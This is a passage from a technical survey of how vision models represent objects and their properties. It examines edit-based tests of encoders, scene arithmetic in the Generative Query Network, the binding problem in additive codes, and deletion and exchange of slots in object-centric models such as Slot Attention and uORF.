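| DINOSAUR slots | 0.374 | 0.116 | 0.640 | 0.021 | 0.137 | 0.395 |
| DINO, DINOSAUR masks | 0.236 | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.547 |

With true masks, exact change falls from 0.817 to 0.135 for DINO and from 0.862 to 0.123 for SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on pictures with captions. The masks give each object's exact location, so a failure to find the objects can't explain the drop. The difference between 0.135 and 0.123 is negligible, about four of the 327 pairs.

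The locality figures are fairly low. In a scene of four objects, DINO's 0.386 would mean that the edited object moved only about 1.9 times as far as the average of the others. Slot Attention has the highest locality and almost the lowest drift, but it gets only 1.1% of exact changes right on familiar pairings and none on unfamiliar ones, despite 86% target accuracy on the latter. Since the familiar score is already so low, most of the failure isn't due to new combinations. A more flexible probe raised the familiar score to 26.9%, which suggests that some of the missing properties are in the slots in a form that a linear probe can't use. On unfamiliar pairings the score stayed at zero.

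The last row of the table shows that low drift can be misleading. It has the lowest drift, but its locality is about what it would be if every object's code moved equally. DINOSAUR's masks cover the objects well, but their average intersection-over-union with the true masks (the shared area divided by the combined area) is only 0.098. At that score, a mask that contains the whole object is about ten times the object's size, so the average inside it is mostly background, which hardly changes from one picture to the next. DINOSAUR's own slots do much better with the same masks.

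Adding a lookalike object made little difference, and DINO with true masks scored 0.823. Adding more objects lowered the scores. Pooled over the three test sets with edits, the score for SigLIP 2 with true masks fell from 0.738 with three objects to 0.601 with six, and the score for DINOSAUR fell from 0.589 to 0.295.

### The encoder or the probe

The unfamiliar pairings are those absent from the probes' training data. DINO and SigLIP 2 were frozen and did not learn from these palettes, so the drop on unfamiliar pairings does not show that the encoders mix up colour and shape.

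A toy code with two numbers shows why this matters. The first number is +1 for the colours that cubes have in training and −1 for those that cylinders have. The second is +1 for a cube and −1 for a cylinder. The code stores colour and shape completely separately, but every training cube is (1, 1) and every training cylinder is (−1, −1), so a linear probe for shape can fit the training data using either number. With the usual penalty on large weights, it gives both the same weight. If red is one of the cylinder colours, a red cube is (−1, 1), so the two numbers cancel and the probe's output favours neither shape. If colour took the values +2 and −2 instead, the probe would weight it more heavily and classify every red cube as a cylinder.

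Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, work out what a code needs for linear probes to transfer to new combinations. For properties with two values, they prove that reliable transfer requires the code to be a sum of one vector per property, with the changes in different properties at right angles to each other. Such a code is also sufficient. But the proof assumes training sets that, for two properties, contain at least three of the four combinations, and the cubes and cylinders in EditCLEVR's training scenes cover only two. The spheres appear in all the colours, which helps a colour probe, but they don't give a shape probe examples of a cube and a cylinder in the same colour.

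This may be why SigLIP 2 has a target accuracy of 0.980 on the 327 unfamiliar pairs but an exact-change score of only 0.123. If most of the edits are colour changes, the colour probe transfers well and the shape probe may be failing. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't break down the pairs by property.

The encoders also matter. DINOv2's probes had a target accuracy of 0.310. They were trained on the same scenes as SigLIP 2's probes, so the difference between the two must come from the codes. Uselis and colleagues also found that the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families only partly have the required structure. A sum of one vector per property explained 40% to 60% of the variance they measured, and encoders with a higher share did better on unseen combinations.

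Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish repeated their test with a small neural network as the probe, and SigLIP 2 scored 0.930 on familiar pairings and 0.021 on unfamiliar ones. The probe could still be responsible for the low score, because it learned from the same pairings as the original. A better check would fit the probes to scenes with both palettes, leave the encoders unchanged, and rerun the test. If exact change recovered, the original probes were at fault.

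### When the whole scene has one vector

If a code has no separate vector for each object, locality can't be computed, but one can still compare how far different edits move the whole code. In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) placed one small target object among 10 to 50 others and encoded the picture with a frozen SigLIP. One kind of edit swapped the target's colour or shape with another object's, so the picture as a whole kept the same colours and shapes. The other kind changed the other objects and kept the target the same.

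They divided the code's variation under the second kind of edit by its movement under the first. The ratio for the plain average of all 729 patch vectors rose from 7.0 with 10 to 19 other objects to 15.4 with 40 or more. The ratio for a learned weighted average that concentrates on the target stayed near 0.3. A probe on the plain average correctly identified the target's colour and shape both before and after the exchange in 3.5% of cases, compared with 2.8% for guessing. A probe on the weighted average did so in 93.5% of cases.

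Averaging explains much of this, because it dilutes the information in the patches. If an edit changes four of the 729 patch vectors, the average of all 729 moves only about 0.5% (4/729) as far as those four did.

One kind of edit changes dozens of objects and the other changes two, so a good description of the whole scene should move further under the first. A high ratio shows that the vector describes the target poorly, but it may still describe the whole scene well.

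### Scoring answers and actions

All these measures test only the code, so a code could pass every one of them even if the rest of the network never used the cube's colour. One can also make the same kind of edit and score the network's final output. This can show that the output depends on a property, but not which part of the code is responsible.

Wang and Gao (2026), in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, tested the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 scenes. They rendered each scene in three versions: the original, one with only the objects' colours swapped, and one with only their positions swapped. They asked the model roughly nine spatial questions per scene and counted how often its answers differed from those for the original.

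| Question | Colours exchanged | Positions exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is closer to a third? | 41.0% | 48.6% |
| Is one object left of, right of, in front of or behind another? | 3.5% | 7.3% |

Wang and Gao argue that a model that relied on positions would almost never change its answer when only the colours change, and conclude that colour overrides position.

All three versions were tested with the same questions, which identify objects by colour. One example is "Which is closer to the magenta cube: the purple sphere or the cyan cube?" If the two cubes exchange colours, "the magenta cube" now refers to the cube in the other place. If the purple sphere exchanges colours with a cylinder, there may be no purple sphere to ask about. Exchanging the colours of two cubes of the same size gives the same picture as exchanging their positions. Even a model that represented the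 layout perfectly would therefore change many of its answers, so it is not surprising that 41.0% and 48.6% are close.

The second row of the table has a different problem. When objects swap positions at random, the correct answer to a left-or-right question should change in about half the cases, but the model's answer changed in 7.3%. The model seems to have given much the same answers whatever the layout, so the 3.5% is not evidence that it ignores colour and attends to position.

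The paper's probes give better support for its claim that colour is more prominent in the code. At the layer Wang and Gao examined, the directions that distinguish colours held 11.9% of the total variance, and those for position held 0.085%. To test the effect on answers, one could recolour only objects the question doesn't mention, using colours it doesn't mention either, so that the correct answer stays the same. One would also want to re-render the scene without an edit, as in EditCLEVR, to measure how often answers change anyway. Wang and Gao report no such baseline.

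Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, took more care to ensure that their edits didn't change the correct behaviour. They trained eight types of agent to find an object in simulated houses, then changed one aspect of a house's appearance at a time. For every altered house, they checked in the simulator that the agent could reach the same floor positions, that its starting points were still valid and that the number of goal objects was the same.

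New materials on the walls, floors and ceilings lowered the average success rate from 0.94 to 0.66, while new lighting lowered it only to 0.92. The size of a change in the picture did not reliably predict its effect on behaviour. For an agent trained from scratch with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, changing only the goal object's appearance lowered the success rate from 0.94 to 0.58, even though it shifted the picture's colour distribution by only about one grey level out of 255. New lighting shifted the distribution by about five grey levels, but that agent's success rate was 0.95.

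The effects of separate edits also aren't additive. This agent's losses from five single changes sum to 0.94, but it lost 0.64 when all five changes were made at once.

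## Adding and subtracting the codes of whole scenes

A single vector for a whole scene has no separate part that can be replaced, but whole codes can still be added and subtracted. In 2018, Eslami and Rezende took the code of a room with a red sphere, subtracted the code of a room with a blue sphere and added the code of a room with a blue cylinder. The decoder of their network, the Generative Query Network (GQN), rendered the result as a red cylinder. Later models have surpassed the GQN, but it is still a good example for working out why such arithmetic succeeds and where it has to fail.

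### Predicting an unseen view

GQN's encoder, which the paper calls the representation network, receives a few pictures of a scene, each with the position and direction of the camera. It encodes every picture separately and adds the results, number by number:

r = ψ(x₁, v₁) + … + ψ(x_M, v_M)

Here x is a picture, v its viewpoint, ψ the encoder and r the scene's code. The decoder, or generation network, receives r and a new viewpoint, and draws the scene from that viewpoint. It also uses random numbers, so if the pictures don't determine part of the scene, such as what stands behind a large object, repeated runs produce different plausible versions of it.

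Training adjusts both networks together to make the true picture from the new viewpoint as likely as possible. The encoder never receives the new viewpoint, so its code has to work for any viewpoint. The training data came from two million simulated rooms, with five pictures of 64 by 64 pixels per room. Each room contained one to three objects, which came in seven shapes and a continuous range of colours.

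Eslami and Rezende built three versions of the encoder. The "pyramid" shrinks each picture in stages to 256 numbers. The "tower" keeps a 16 by 16 grid with 256 numbers at each position. The "pool" version computes a similar grid and averages it into a single vector of 256 numbers. The tower learned fastest, and most of the paper's experiments use it. However, the analyses of the code use the pool version unless otherwise stated.

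All three codes depend on the camera. With the tower encoder, turning the camera by about 40 degrees changed the code roughly as much as moving all the objects to random places. With the pool encoder, moving the objects always changed the code more than turning the camera did.

### Whether a property always moves the code the same way

The first test of how the code is organised was a *trajectory analysis*. When a sphere's hue changes in small steps, from red through green and blue back to red, and everything else in the room stays the same, the codes trace a path. Subtracting each code from the next gives the direction of each step. Eslami and Rezende repeated the same hue steps with other objects and cameras, then computed the cosine similarity between matching steps. The similarity is 1 if two steps point the same way and 0 if their directions are unrelated. They did the same for shape,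 size, position and light direction.

They used two controls. In the first, they shifted each path by a random number of steps, so that a step from red to orange in one room might line up with a step from green to blue in another. This works well for hue, whose path is a loop, but less well for a property that moves the code along a straight line, because all steps then point the same way and shifting them changes nothing. In the second, they ran the analysis on pixels, after summing the pictures of each room as GQN sums their codes.

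With the pool and pyramid encoders, changing any of the properties moved the code in similar directions across rooms, to varying extents. With the pool encoder, the directions were least similar for object position. With the tower encoder, and with a variational autoencoder trained on the same pictures, the directions were not similar for any property.

Hue was the only object property that also passed the test in the pixels, so the pool encoder's result for hue doesn't show that training created this regularity. The encoder still had to preserve it, which the tower failed to do. The results for shape and size are better evidence that the encoder reorganised its input.

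### A combination left out of training

For the second test, Eslami and Rezende trained a GQN on rooms with red objects and spheres of other colours, but no red spheres. They then gave it pictures of a red sphere and had it draw the room. It could draw red spheres, but drew a red cylinder instead in roughly 30% to 50% of samples. They call the result an existence proof and note that the effect isn't completely robust.

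The drawings don't show which network caused the mistake. The encoder may have produced a code close to that of a red cylinder. Or the decoder, which had learned from its training rooms that red things are never spheres, may have drawn a cylinder from a code that correctly specified a sphere. A probe for shape, trained on other colours and applied to the codes of red spheres, could help distinguish these cases. The same doubt applies to any edit meant to produce an unfamiliar combination of properties, since a decoder can draw the wrong object from a correctly edited code.

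### Why the arithmetic works

The third test added and subtracted the codes of whole scenes, which Eslami and Rezende call *scene algebra*. It worked for the colours of spheres, cylinders and triangles, and for the direction of the light. For example, a sphere lit from the east, minus a sphere lit from the west, plus a triangle lit from the west, gave a triangle lit from the east. They also report that it could recombine properties when objects were in different positions. They present these results as example pictures and give no success rate.

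To see why it works, write the code of a room with one object of colour c and shape s as

r(c, s) = m + a_c + b_s + e_cs

The term m covers everything the rooms share, including the walls, the light, the cameras and the object's position. The term a_c depends only on colour, and b_s only on shape. The *interaction term* e_cs is the remainder specific to each combination of colour and shape. Any set of codes can be written this way, so the question is how large the interaction terms are.

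Put these sums into the red-cylinder example:

r(red, sphere) − r(blue, sphere) + r(blue, cylinder)
= m + a_red + b_cylinder + e_red,sphere − e_blue,sphere + e_blue,cylinder

The blue and sphere terms have cancelled, and one copy of m remains, because the calculation adds two codes and subtracts one. The colour and shape terms are exactly those of a red cylinder. But the correct code would end in e_red,cylinder, and the result has three other interaction terms in its place. The error is therefore

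e_red,sphere − e_blue,sphere + e_blue,cylinder − e_red,cylinder

This equals the change in the code when a blue sphere turns red, minus the change when a blue cylinder turns red. The arithmetic is exact if recolouring moves the code by the same vector whatever the shape. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that a set of codes is a sum of one vector per property if and only if the difference between two codes never depends on the properties they share. They also show that averages give the closest such sum. With equal weights, m is the mean of all the codes, a_red is the mean of the red ones minus m, and the other property vectors are computed the same way.

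The following code has one number for colour, one for shape and one for the interaction, with m set to zero.

| | Colour | Shape | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red sphere | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue sphere | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Blue cylinder | −3 | −2 | 1 |
| Result of the arithmetic | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| True code of a red cylinder | 3 | −2 | −1 |

The first two numbers of the result are right, but the third is off by 4. With two colours and two shapes, the error is always four times a single interaction term, provided the terms are computed from averages. The third number is 3, but the encoder only produces 1 or −1 there, so the result is an off-distribution code.

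Whether the picture is right depends on how the decoder handles such a code. Suppose it draws the object whose true code is nearest to the result. The result is 4.0 from the red cylinder and 4.5 from the red sphere, so the decoder draws a red cylinder despite the error. If the interaction numbers were 2 and −2, the result would be (3, −2, 6), which is 8.0 from the red cylinder and 5.7 from the red sphere, so the decoder would draw the red sphere that the calculation started from. A correct picture therefore shows that the interaction is small enough for this decoder, but not that the code is a pure sum.

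The trajectory analysis can't settle this either, because cosine similarity ignores length. If recolouring moves a sphere's code by (2, 0) and a cylinder's by (4, 0), the similarity is 1, but the change measured on the sphere is half as long as the one needed to recolour the cylinder.

For current image encoders, Uselis and colleagues explained 40% to 60% of the variance with one vector per property, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. They first rescaled the code so that a few dominant directions couldn't inflate the score, which can't be converted directly into a success rate for scene algebra. *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning* (2026) tested combined edits more directly, on pictures of grids with coloured cells. Recolouring and moving combined accurately when both changes were measured from the same starting picture.

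### Where the arithmetic broke

Eslami and Rezende show three kinds of failure. In the first, they added the codes of three rooms, which contained a green cylinder, a blue cylinder and a red triangle respectively, but the decoder did not draw a room with all three objects.

This is partly because, in the formula, adding three codes without subtracting any leaves three copies of m, so the walls, the floor and the light all count three times. GQN also encodes pictures separately and adds the results, so the sum of three rooms' codes is exactly the code it would compute if it received all their pictures as views of one room. In training, a longer sum always meant more evidence about the same objects rather than additional objects.

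One could subtract the code of an empty room twice to leave a single m, although GQN's training rooms always had at least one object. Even then, the objects' contributions may not be additive. *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning* compared how adding a coloured cell changes the code of an empty grid and that of an occupied one. The two changes pointed in similar directions, but their magnitudes weren't additive.

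The second failure involved size. Small red sphere minus small blue sphere plus large blue triangle should give a large red triangle, since the small size of the two spheres cancels. It didn't, which suggests an interaction between colour and size, or between colour, size and shape. A large object covers more pixels, so recolouring it may move the code further than recolouring a small one. If so, the colour change measured on the small spheres would have been too short for the large triangle, though this example alone isn't enough to establish that.

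The third failure involved camera views. The paper describes scene algebra as failing across different sets of views, but in its example pictures the arithmetic worked with different views if the objects stood in the same position. It failed when both views and positions differed. The code may contain an interaction between view and position, which is plausible because together they determine where an object appears in a picture. Alternatively, the decoder may tolerate the small error from each difference alone but not the two errors combined. Varying the distance between the positions, and separately the angle between the cameras, would help to decide between these explanations.

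### Why a pure sum cannot hold two objects

Interaction terms look like a defect so far, but a scene with two objects can't do without them. Suppose the code of our table is the sum of its objects' codes, and each object's code is only a colour term plus a shape term. Then

red cube + blue sphere = a_red + b_cube + a_blue + b_sphere = blue cube + red sphere

The two scenes have the same code. This is the binding problem in additive form, which Greff and colleagues call the *superposition catastrophe*.

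With interaction terms, the code of the first scene minus that of the second is

e_red,cube + e_blue,sphere − e_blue,cube − e_red,sphere

This difference between the two scenes' codes is, apart from its sign, the error that scene algebra makes when it computes a red cube from a red sphere, a blue sphere and a blue cube. The two scenes can therefore be told apart only if the algebra is inexact. In the numerical example, with a cube in place of the cylinder, red cube plus blue sphere gives (0, 0, −2) and blue cube plus red sphere gives (0, 0, 2). The sums differ only in the interaction number, by 4, which is the size of the earlier error.

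A pure sum also gives no way to choose which object to edit. If a scene contains a blue cube and a blue cylinder, adding the difference between a red sphere and a blue sphere gives a sum that contains one red, one blue, one cube and one cylinder, but doesn't determine which object is red. The examples of scene algebra that worked avoid this problem because each room contains a single object, so they don't test whether an edit leaves other objects unchanged.

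A code can also use position to bind properties to objects. If it records "red on the left" and "cube on the left" as separate facts, it binds red to the cube without a term for red cubes. The tower encoder's grid makes this easy, which may explain the two results that distinguish the tower. Eslami and Rezende trained GQNs on rooms with up to three objects and tested them on rooms with four and seven. The tower version worked on both, apart from small artefacts in some pictures. The pool version was mostly accurate with four objects, though a pink triangle's colour varied between drawings, and it failed with seven. They attribute the tower's advantage to its spatial layout, and suggest that the pool version binds properties in a way that assumes a maximum number of objects.

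The encoder that failed the trajectory analysis was therefore the best at handling additional objects. On a grid, recolouring an object changes different numbers depending on where the object is, so one would expect the directions to differ between rooms. Position can't fully explain the failure, because pixels also depend on position and hue still passed the test on pixels. The paper reports that the tower's encoding of colour also depended on the object's shape.

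### Binding in a current summary vector

Many current image encoders produce one vector for the whole picture as well as a grid of patch vectors. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much binding information DINOv2's summary vector contains. Each picture showed 18 objects in six colours and six shapes, and they trained probes to predict which combinations of colour and shape were present. From the probes' errors, they estimated how much of the uncertainty about these combinations the code removes. The best probe on the summary vector removed 48.5%, and a probe on all the patch vectors removed 92.2%.

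A linear probe on the summary vector removed 0.8% of the uncertainty that remains once the colours and shapes in the picture are known. A quadratic probe, which can multiply the code's numbers with one another, removed 37.9%, and a much larger neural network removed only slightly more, 42.4%. Huang and colleagues also tried a restricted quadratic probe that multiplies a reading of colour by a reading of shape, and it found all but 2.4 of the 17.9 bits that the full quadratic probe found.

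DINOv2 therefore doesn't store binding as the numerical example does, where a linear probe could read it from the third number. The results would fit a code that holds a rough map for each colour and each shape, showing where it appears in the scene. Multiplying the red map by the square map, place by place, would show whether there is a red square, which neither map shows by itself. If the code works like this, turning one square red means changing the colour maps at that square's location, and a colour vector measured on an object elsewhere would change them in the wrong place.

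### From one vector to a set

Later work changed the format of the code instead of improving the arithmetic. The model in *ROOTS* (Chen, Deng and Ahn, 2020) still uses GQN, but applies it to one object at a time. It first estimates each object's centre in three-dimensional space, then projects that point into every picture to find the object. It cuts out the surrounding patches and passes them to a small GQN that encodes the object's appearance. Position and appearance remain separate, so moving an object only requires changing its coordinates.

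Chen and colleagues combined the codes of nine objects from three rooms and rendered a room with all nine, although no training room had more than three. Scene algebra failed at this kind of addition. They also trained classifiers on the codes of ROOTS and of a later, more consistent version of GQN. The classifiers correctly identified the two objects closest together 84.7% of the time with ROOTS and 12.5% with GQN. The gap was much smaller for identifying the object nearest to the centre of the space, at 90.4% against 81.3%. GQN's code evidently contained a good deal of information about individual objects, but in a form that made comparing pairs of them much harder.

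*Object Scene Representation Transformer* (Sajjadi, Duckworth and colleagues, 2022) combined slots with GQN's training goal of predicting unseen views, and moved to scenes of 16 to 32 objects. It measured how well the slots' regions matched the true objects, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. The model scored 0.812 when it had to predict unseen views. When it only had to redraw the views it received, its pictures became more accurate but the score fell to 0.198. Predicting unseen views wasn't sufficient for a high score. With a decoder that freely mixed information from all the slots, the model scored 0.330, even though its pictures were slightly better than with the standard decoder.

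Arithmetic still works in these newer codes, but it can act on one object at a time. *LinSlot* (2026), for example, adds the difference between two slots to a third. Adding an object needs no arithmetic. In one example, Sajjadi and colleagues put a slot from another scene into the set, and the decoder drew the new object with correct occlusion. The existing slots kept their values, whereas adding an object to GQN's sum can change every number in the code.

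## Replacing a whole object where each object has its own vector

When each object has its own slot, we replace the red cube on our table with a green cylinder from another scene by swapping the cube's vector for the cylinder's. Whether the decoder then draws the right scene depends on what the encoder put into each slot and how the decoder combines the slots.

### How Slot Attention divides a picture

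Slot Attention turns feature vectors x₁, …, x_N, one for each small region of the picture, into K slots s₁, …, s_K. An ordinary image network computes the feature vectors and adds information about their positions. Locatello and colleagues used seven slots for scenes of up to six objects. The slots begin as random vectors from a single learned distribution and go through three rounds of the same steps.

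1. Compare every region with every slot. Learned matrices k and q bring both to a common length D, and the score M_ij = k(x_i) · q(s_j) / √D is high if region i fits slot j.
2. Divide each region among the slots with a softmax: A_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il). The sum runs over the slots, so each region's shares add up to 1.
3. Average the regions for each slot, weighted by its shares: u_j = Σ_i A_ij v(x_i) / Σ_i A_ij, where v is a third learned matrix.
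4. Update each slot from its old value and u_j, using a small recurrent network that all slots share.

Suppose there are two slots and three regions: one on the cube, one on the sphere and one on the border between them. The cube region scores 2 with slot A and 0 with slot B, the sphere region scores 0 and 2, and the border region scores 1 with both. Slot A's shares of the three regions are then 0.88, 0.12 and 0.50. Dividing these by their sum gives weights of 0.59, 0.08 and 0.33, so slot A moves towards the cube and will probably have a larger share of it in the next round.

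The slots compete in step 2, because when one slot gets a larger share of a region, less is left for the others. Ordinary attention normalises over the regions rather than over the slots, so both slots could put all their weight on the cube and none on the sphere. Locatello and colleagues tried this and got much worse results.

*Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* calls the final slots a "disentangled, object-centric summary of the scene", but the equations only ensure that the slots divide up the whole picture. The division could follow colours or areas instead of objects. In one of five training runs on pictures of simple block shapes, Locatello and colleagues got slots that divided the picture into stripes.

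### How a mixture decoder combines the slots

To draw each slot separately, Locatello and colleagues' decoder copies the slot's vector to every position on a grid, adds the coordinates and runs a convolutional network, with the same weights for all slots. For each pixel p, this gives a colour c_j(p) and a mask score a_j(p). A softmax turns the scores into masks, and the final picture is the weighted sum of the drawings:

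picture(p) = Σ_j m_j(p) c_j(p), with m_j(p) = exp(a_j(p)) / Σ_l exp(a_l(p))

The masks also determine which object is in front. Each score depends on only one slot, so the scores at any pixel give a fixed front-to-back order. If the sphere should hide the cube at a pixel, the sphere's slot has to produce the higher score there, whatever else is in the scene.

### Deleting, inserting and exchanging slots

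The general procedure for object replacement applies here, but matching slots to objects needs some care. Because the slots start at random, the cube may be in slot 3 the first time one encodes a picture and in slot 5 the next. *Unsupervised Discovery of Object Radiance Fields* (Yu, Guibas and Wu, 2021) matches an object to the slot whose mask has the largest intersection-over-union with the object's true mask. *SIMONe* (Kabra, Zoran and colleagues, 2021) uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing of slots and objects with the smallest total difference between masks.

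Neither rule guarantees a good match. If one slot covers both the cube and the sphere, the largest-overlap rule can assign it to both objects, while one-to-one pairing assigns one of them a leftover slot. Researchers should set a minimum overlap in advance and report how many objects fall below it.

After matching, there are three operations.

- *Deletion* removes the cube's slot from the set. If the cube disappears and everything else stays, no other slot was needed to draw it and its slot drew nothing else. Overwriting the slot with zeros is not the same, because the decoder would still draw something from the zeros.
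- *Insertion* adds the green cylinder's slot from the donor scene. It tests whether that slot contains enough to redraw the cylinder without the rest of its scene.
- *Exchange* does both at once. It tests whether the cylinder still looks right among new objects, with the correct parts hidden and the correct shadows.

A whole slot brings its object's position along, so putting the cylinder exactly where the cube stood requires editing part of a slot.

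### Why deletion succeeds almost by construction

With a mixture decoder, one can work out the picture after a deletion without running the decoder again. Removing slot j doesn't affect the other slots' colours or mask scores, since the decoder computes each of them from one slot. Only the masks change, because the softmax now has one term fewer:

new m_k(p) = m_k(p) / (1 − m_j(p))

Deleting the cube leaves the picture unchanged wherever the cube's mask is close to 0. The sphere therefore remains after the cube is deleted, no matter how poorly the cube's slot describes the cube, and even if the slot describes a stripe of the picture. The cube's disappearance isn't new evidence either, because the saved masks and drawings already show whether another slot draws part of it.

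Deleting an object may leave a gap that is filled badly. Suppose the mask scores at a pixel on the cube are 6 for the cube, 1 for the background and −1 for the sphere, which give masks of 0.992, 0.007 and 0.001. After the cube is deleted, the background's mask rises to 0.88 and the sphere's to 0.12, so about an eighth of the pixel's new colour comes from the sphere's slot. In training, the colour that slot produced there had a weight of only 0.001, so training barely constrained it. The edited image may therefore show a faint ghost where the cube stood, though a gap on a plain background is easy to fill well.

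Insertion has a similar guarantee, because the cylinder's slot produces the same drawing whatever other slots are present, and only its mask scores are compared with theirs. A failed exchange therefore points to a slot that was already incomplete or mixed, or to mask scores that give the wrong order when slots from two scenes are combined.

Decoders that combine slots before drawing make these tests harder to pass. The decoder in Sajjadi and colleagues' Object Scene Representation Transformer (OSRT) runs a network over all the slots to compute a weight for each slot at each pixel, then draws the pixel from the weighted average of the slots. Where one slot has nearly all the weight, the colour still comes almost entirely from that slot, but removing a slot can change the weights anywhere in the image.

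*QASA* (2026) lists two other families of decoders. Autoregressive decoders produce a picture piece by piece, and diffusion decoders, such as SlotDiffusion's, produce it by removing noise in steps. *DORSal* (Jabri, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) attached a diffusion decoder to frozen OSRT slots. At every step, this decoder can use all the slots for every part of the picture, so its design doesn't prevent the sphere from changing when someone deletes the cube.

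### Which edits have scores

Most published insertions and exchanges come as example pictures that the researchers chose. The table separates these from edits with measured results.

| Work | Edit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kabra and colleagues | Combine objects from three rooms | One example |
| Sajjadi and colleagues | Remove a slot, or add one from another scene | One example of each |
| Yu and colleagues | Move a chair, or replace the background | Comparison with true pictures, 500 scenes |
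| Jabri and colleagues | Remove each slot in turn | Comparison with true masks |
| Jabri and colleagues | Combine half the slots of two scenes | Examples |
| *When Slots Compete* | Remove or insert an object, or swap backgrounds | Examples |
| *When Slots Compete* | Generate pictures from recombined slots | Realism score |

SIMONe learns from video. It has up to 16 object vectors, which stay constant throughout the video, and one vector per frame for the camera and lighting. Kabra and colleagues combined selected objects from three simulated rooms and rendered them from three viewpoints, using a frame vector from each room. The result looks plausible, but SIMONe's mixture decoder draws each object from its own vector and the frame vector, so recombination should work whenever each object vector is complete.

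Their probes give measured evidence that doesn't depend on the decoder. In videos with moving objects, a small neural network predicted an object's position from that object's vector and the time with an R² of 0.87. The R² was −0.06 when it used the vectors of all the other objects. The object's position was therefore readable from its own vector, and apparently only from that one.

**uORF**, Yu and colleagues' model, turns each slot into a radiance field, a function that gives a colour and a density for every point in space. The renderer combines the fields and follows a ray from the camera through each pixel, so dense points close to the camera hide those behind them. Occlusion follows from the objects' positions in space, so the slots don't need to store which object is in front.

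For each of 500 test scenes, they moved one chair to a random place and compared four rendered views with the true images of the rearranged room. In a second test, they replaced the background with one from another scene. The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels. Higher is better, and a drop of 10 decibels means the squared error is ten times as large. The first column shows the score for new views of unedited scenes, from a separate test on the same dataset.

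| Model | No edit | Chair moved | Background replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code for the whole scene | 28.13 | 23.18 | 25.42 |
| uORF without a separate background slot | 27.86 | 24.55 | 26.68 |
| uORF | 29.60 | 29.26 | 29.53 |

Moving a chair raises uORF's squared error by only about 8% (0.34 decibels). For the model with a single code, Yu and colleagues had to cut out the chair's region of space and move it, which roughly tripled the error. The gap between the models is much wider after the edit than before, so rendering quality alone can't explain it.

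The test is still easy. All the chairs have the same shape, and there are only three backgrounds, so a background slot needs to encode little more than which room it is. Moving a chair also doesn't require changing its slot, because the renderer can look up the chair's field at shifted coordinates. A good score then shows that the field contains little besides the chair, but not that the slot has an editable position.

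When Sajjadi and colleagues removed a large object's slot from OSRT's representation of a scene, the decoder drew the objects behind it. The large object had hidden them in the rendered view, but the encoder had received five views of the scene, so their slots could contain what the other views showed.

Jabri and colleagues turned deletion into a measurement, using the same dataset of crowded scenes as the OSRT experiments.

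1. Render the scene with all its slots, then once more without each slot.
2. Subtract each edited picture from the unedited one to find the pixels that changed.
3. Smooth the differences, and assign every pixel to the slot whose deletion changed it most.
4. Compare the resulting regions with the true masks of the objects.

The average intersection-over-union was 45.8%, and the adjusted Rand index, the matching score from the OSRT experiments, was 70.0%. The OSRT that supplied the slots had learned from true masks and scored 50.0% and 75.5%. The decoder therefore kept most of the separation between objects, even though it didn't enforce it.

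The measure can miss side effects on other objects, though. If deleting the cube changes the sphere slightly, but deleting the sphere changes it more, the sphere's pixels are still assigned to the sphere's slot and the score doesn't drop. Checking whether the other objects stayed the same would require measuring the change inside their masks directly. The method can also miss a successful deletion if the area behind the object is the same colour as the object.

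### One object in two slots, or two in one

When an object is split across two slots, deleting one slot can fail in two ways. If one slot draws the left half of a cube and the other draws the right half, deleting one removes only half the cube. If both draw the whole cube, each with a mask of 0.495 and the background with 0.01, deleting one raises the other's mask to 0.98. The cube barely changes, so someone who looked only at the output might conclude that the deleted slot did not represent it.

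*When Slots Compete* tries to repair such cases by merging slots. It measures the overlap between the attention maps p and q of two slots, where p_n and q_n are their shares of region n:

overlap = Σ_n p_n q_n / Σ_n (p_n + q_n − p_n q_n)

If the overlap exceeds a threshold, the method replaces both slots with their average, giving more weight to the slot that covers more of the picture. It then repeats the process with the remaining slots.

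The overlap can't exceed 1/3, because a region's shares add up to 1. Two slots that each take half of every region of the cube reach this maximum, since 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Two slots that take separate halves of the cube have an overlap of 0, so the method doesn't merge them, even though neither contains the whole cube. The method should therefore help when slots duplicate an object, but not when they divide it cleanly.

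The paper applied merging to a trained SlotDiffusion model on pictures of textured objects. In its examples, deleting an object leaves parts of it behind with the original slots but removes it completely with the merged slots. For pictures generated from recombined slots, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, fell from 35.26 to 29.74 (lower is better). A scene with the wrong objects could still look realistic, so FID doesn't show whether the requested objects appeared.

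The average intersection-over-union for segmentation rose from 57.20 to 64.47 with one-to-one matching between slots and objects, but fell from 61.50 to 60.50 when every object could use whichever slot fitted it best. Merging may have removed many duplicates but also joined a few things that belonged apart.

The opposite problem occurs when two objects share a slot, because deleting one also deletes the other. *When Slots Compete* shows a photograph in which DINOSAUR put two people and part of a boat into the same slot. Training with merging gave each person a separate slot. Merging itself can only reduce the number of slots, but training with it also changes what the encoder learns.

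Yu and colleagues found a more extreme version in uORF. All the object slots occasionally had nearly the same attention map, and each produced either nothing or all the objects at once. A different random start usually fixed this. Researchers who keep only successful starts should therefore report how many they discarded.

### Backgrounds that follow the object

Locatello and colleagues' method usually spreads the background evenly across slots. In one experiment with 11 slots, only one of five trained models gave the background its own slot. Sharing helps deletion, because the remaining slots can fill the gap, but it discolours the background when a replacement slot comes from a scene with a different one. If seven slots share a grey background equally and one is replaced by a slot from a brown room, every background pixel becomes one-seventh brown. CLEVR's plain grey background hides this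 fault, so an exchange test needs scenes with different backgrounds.

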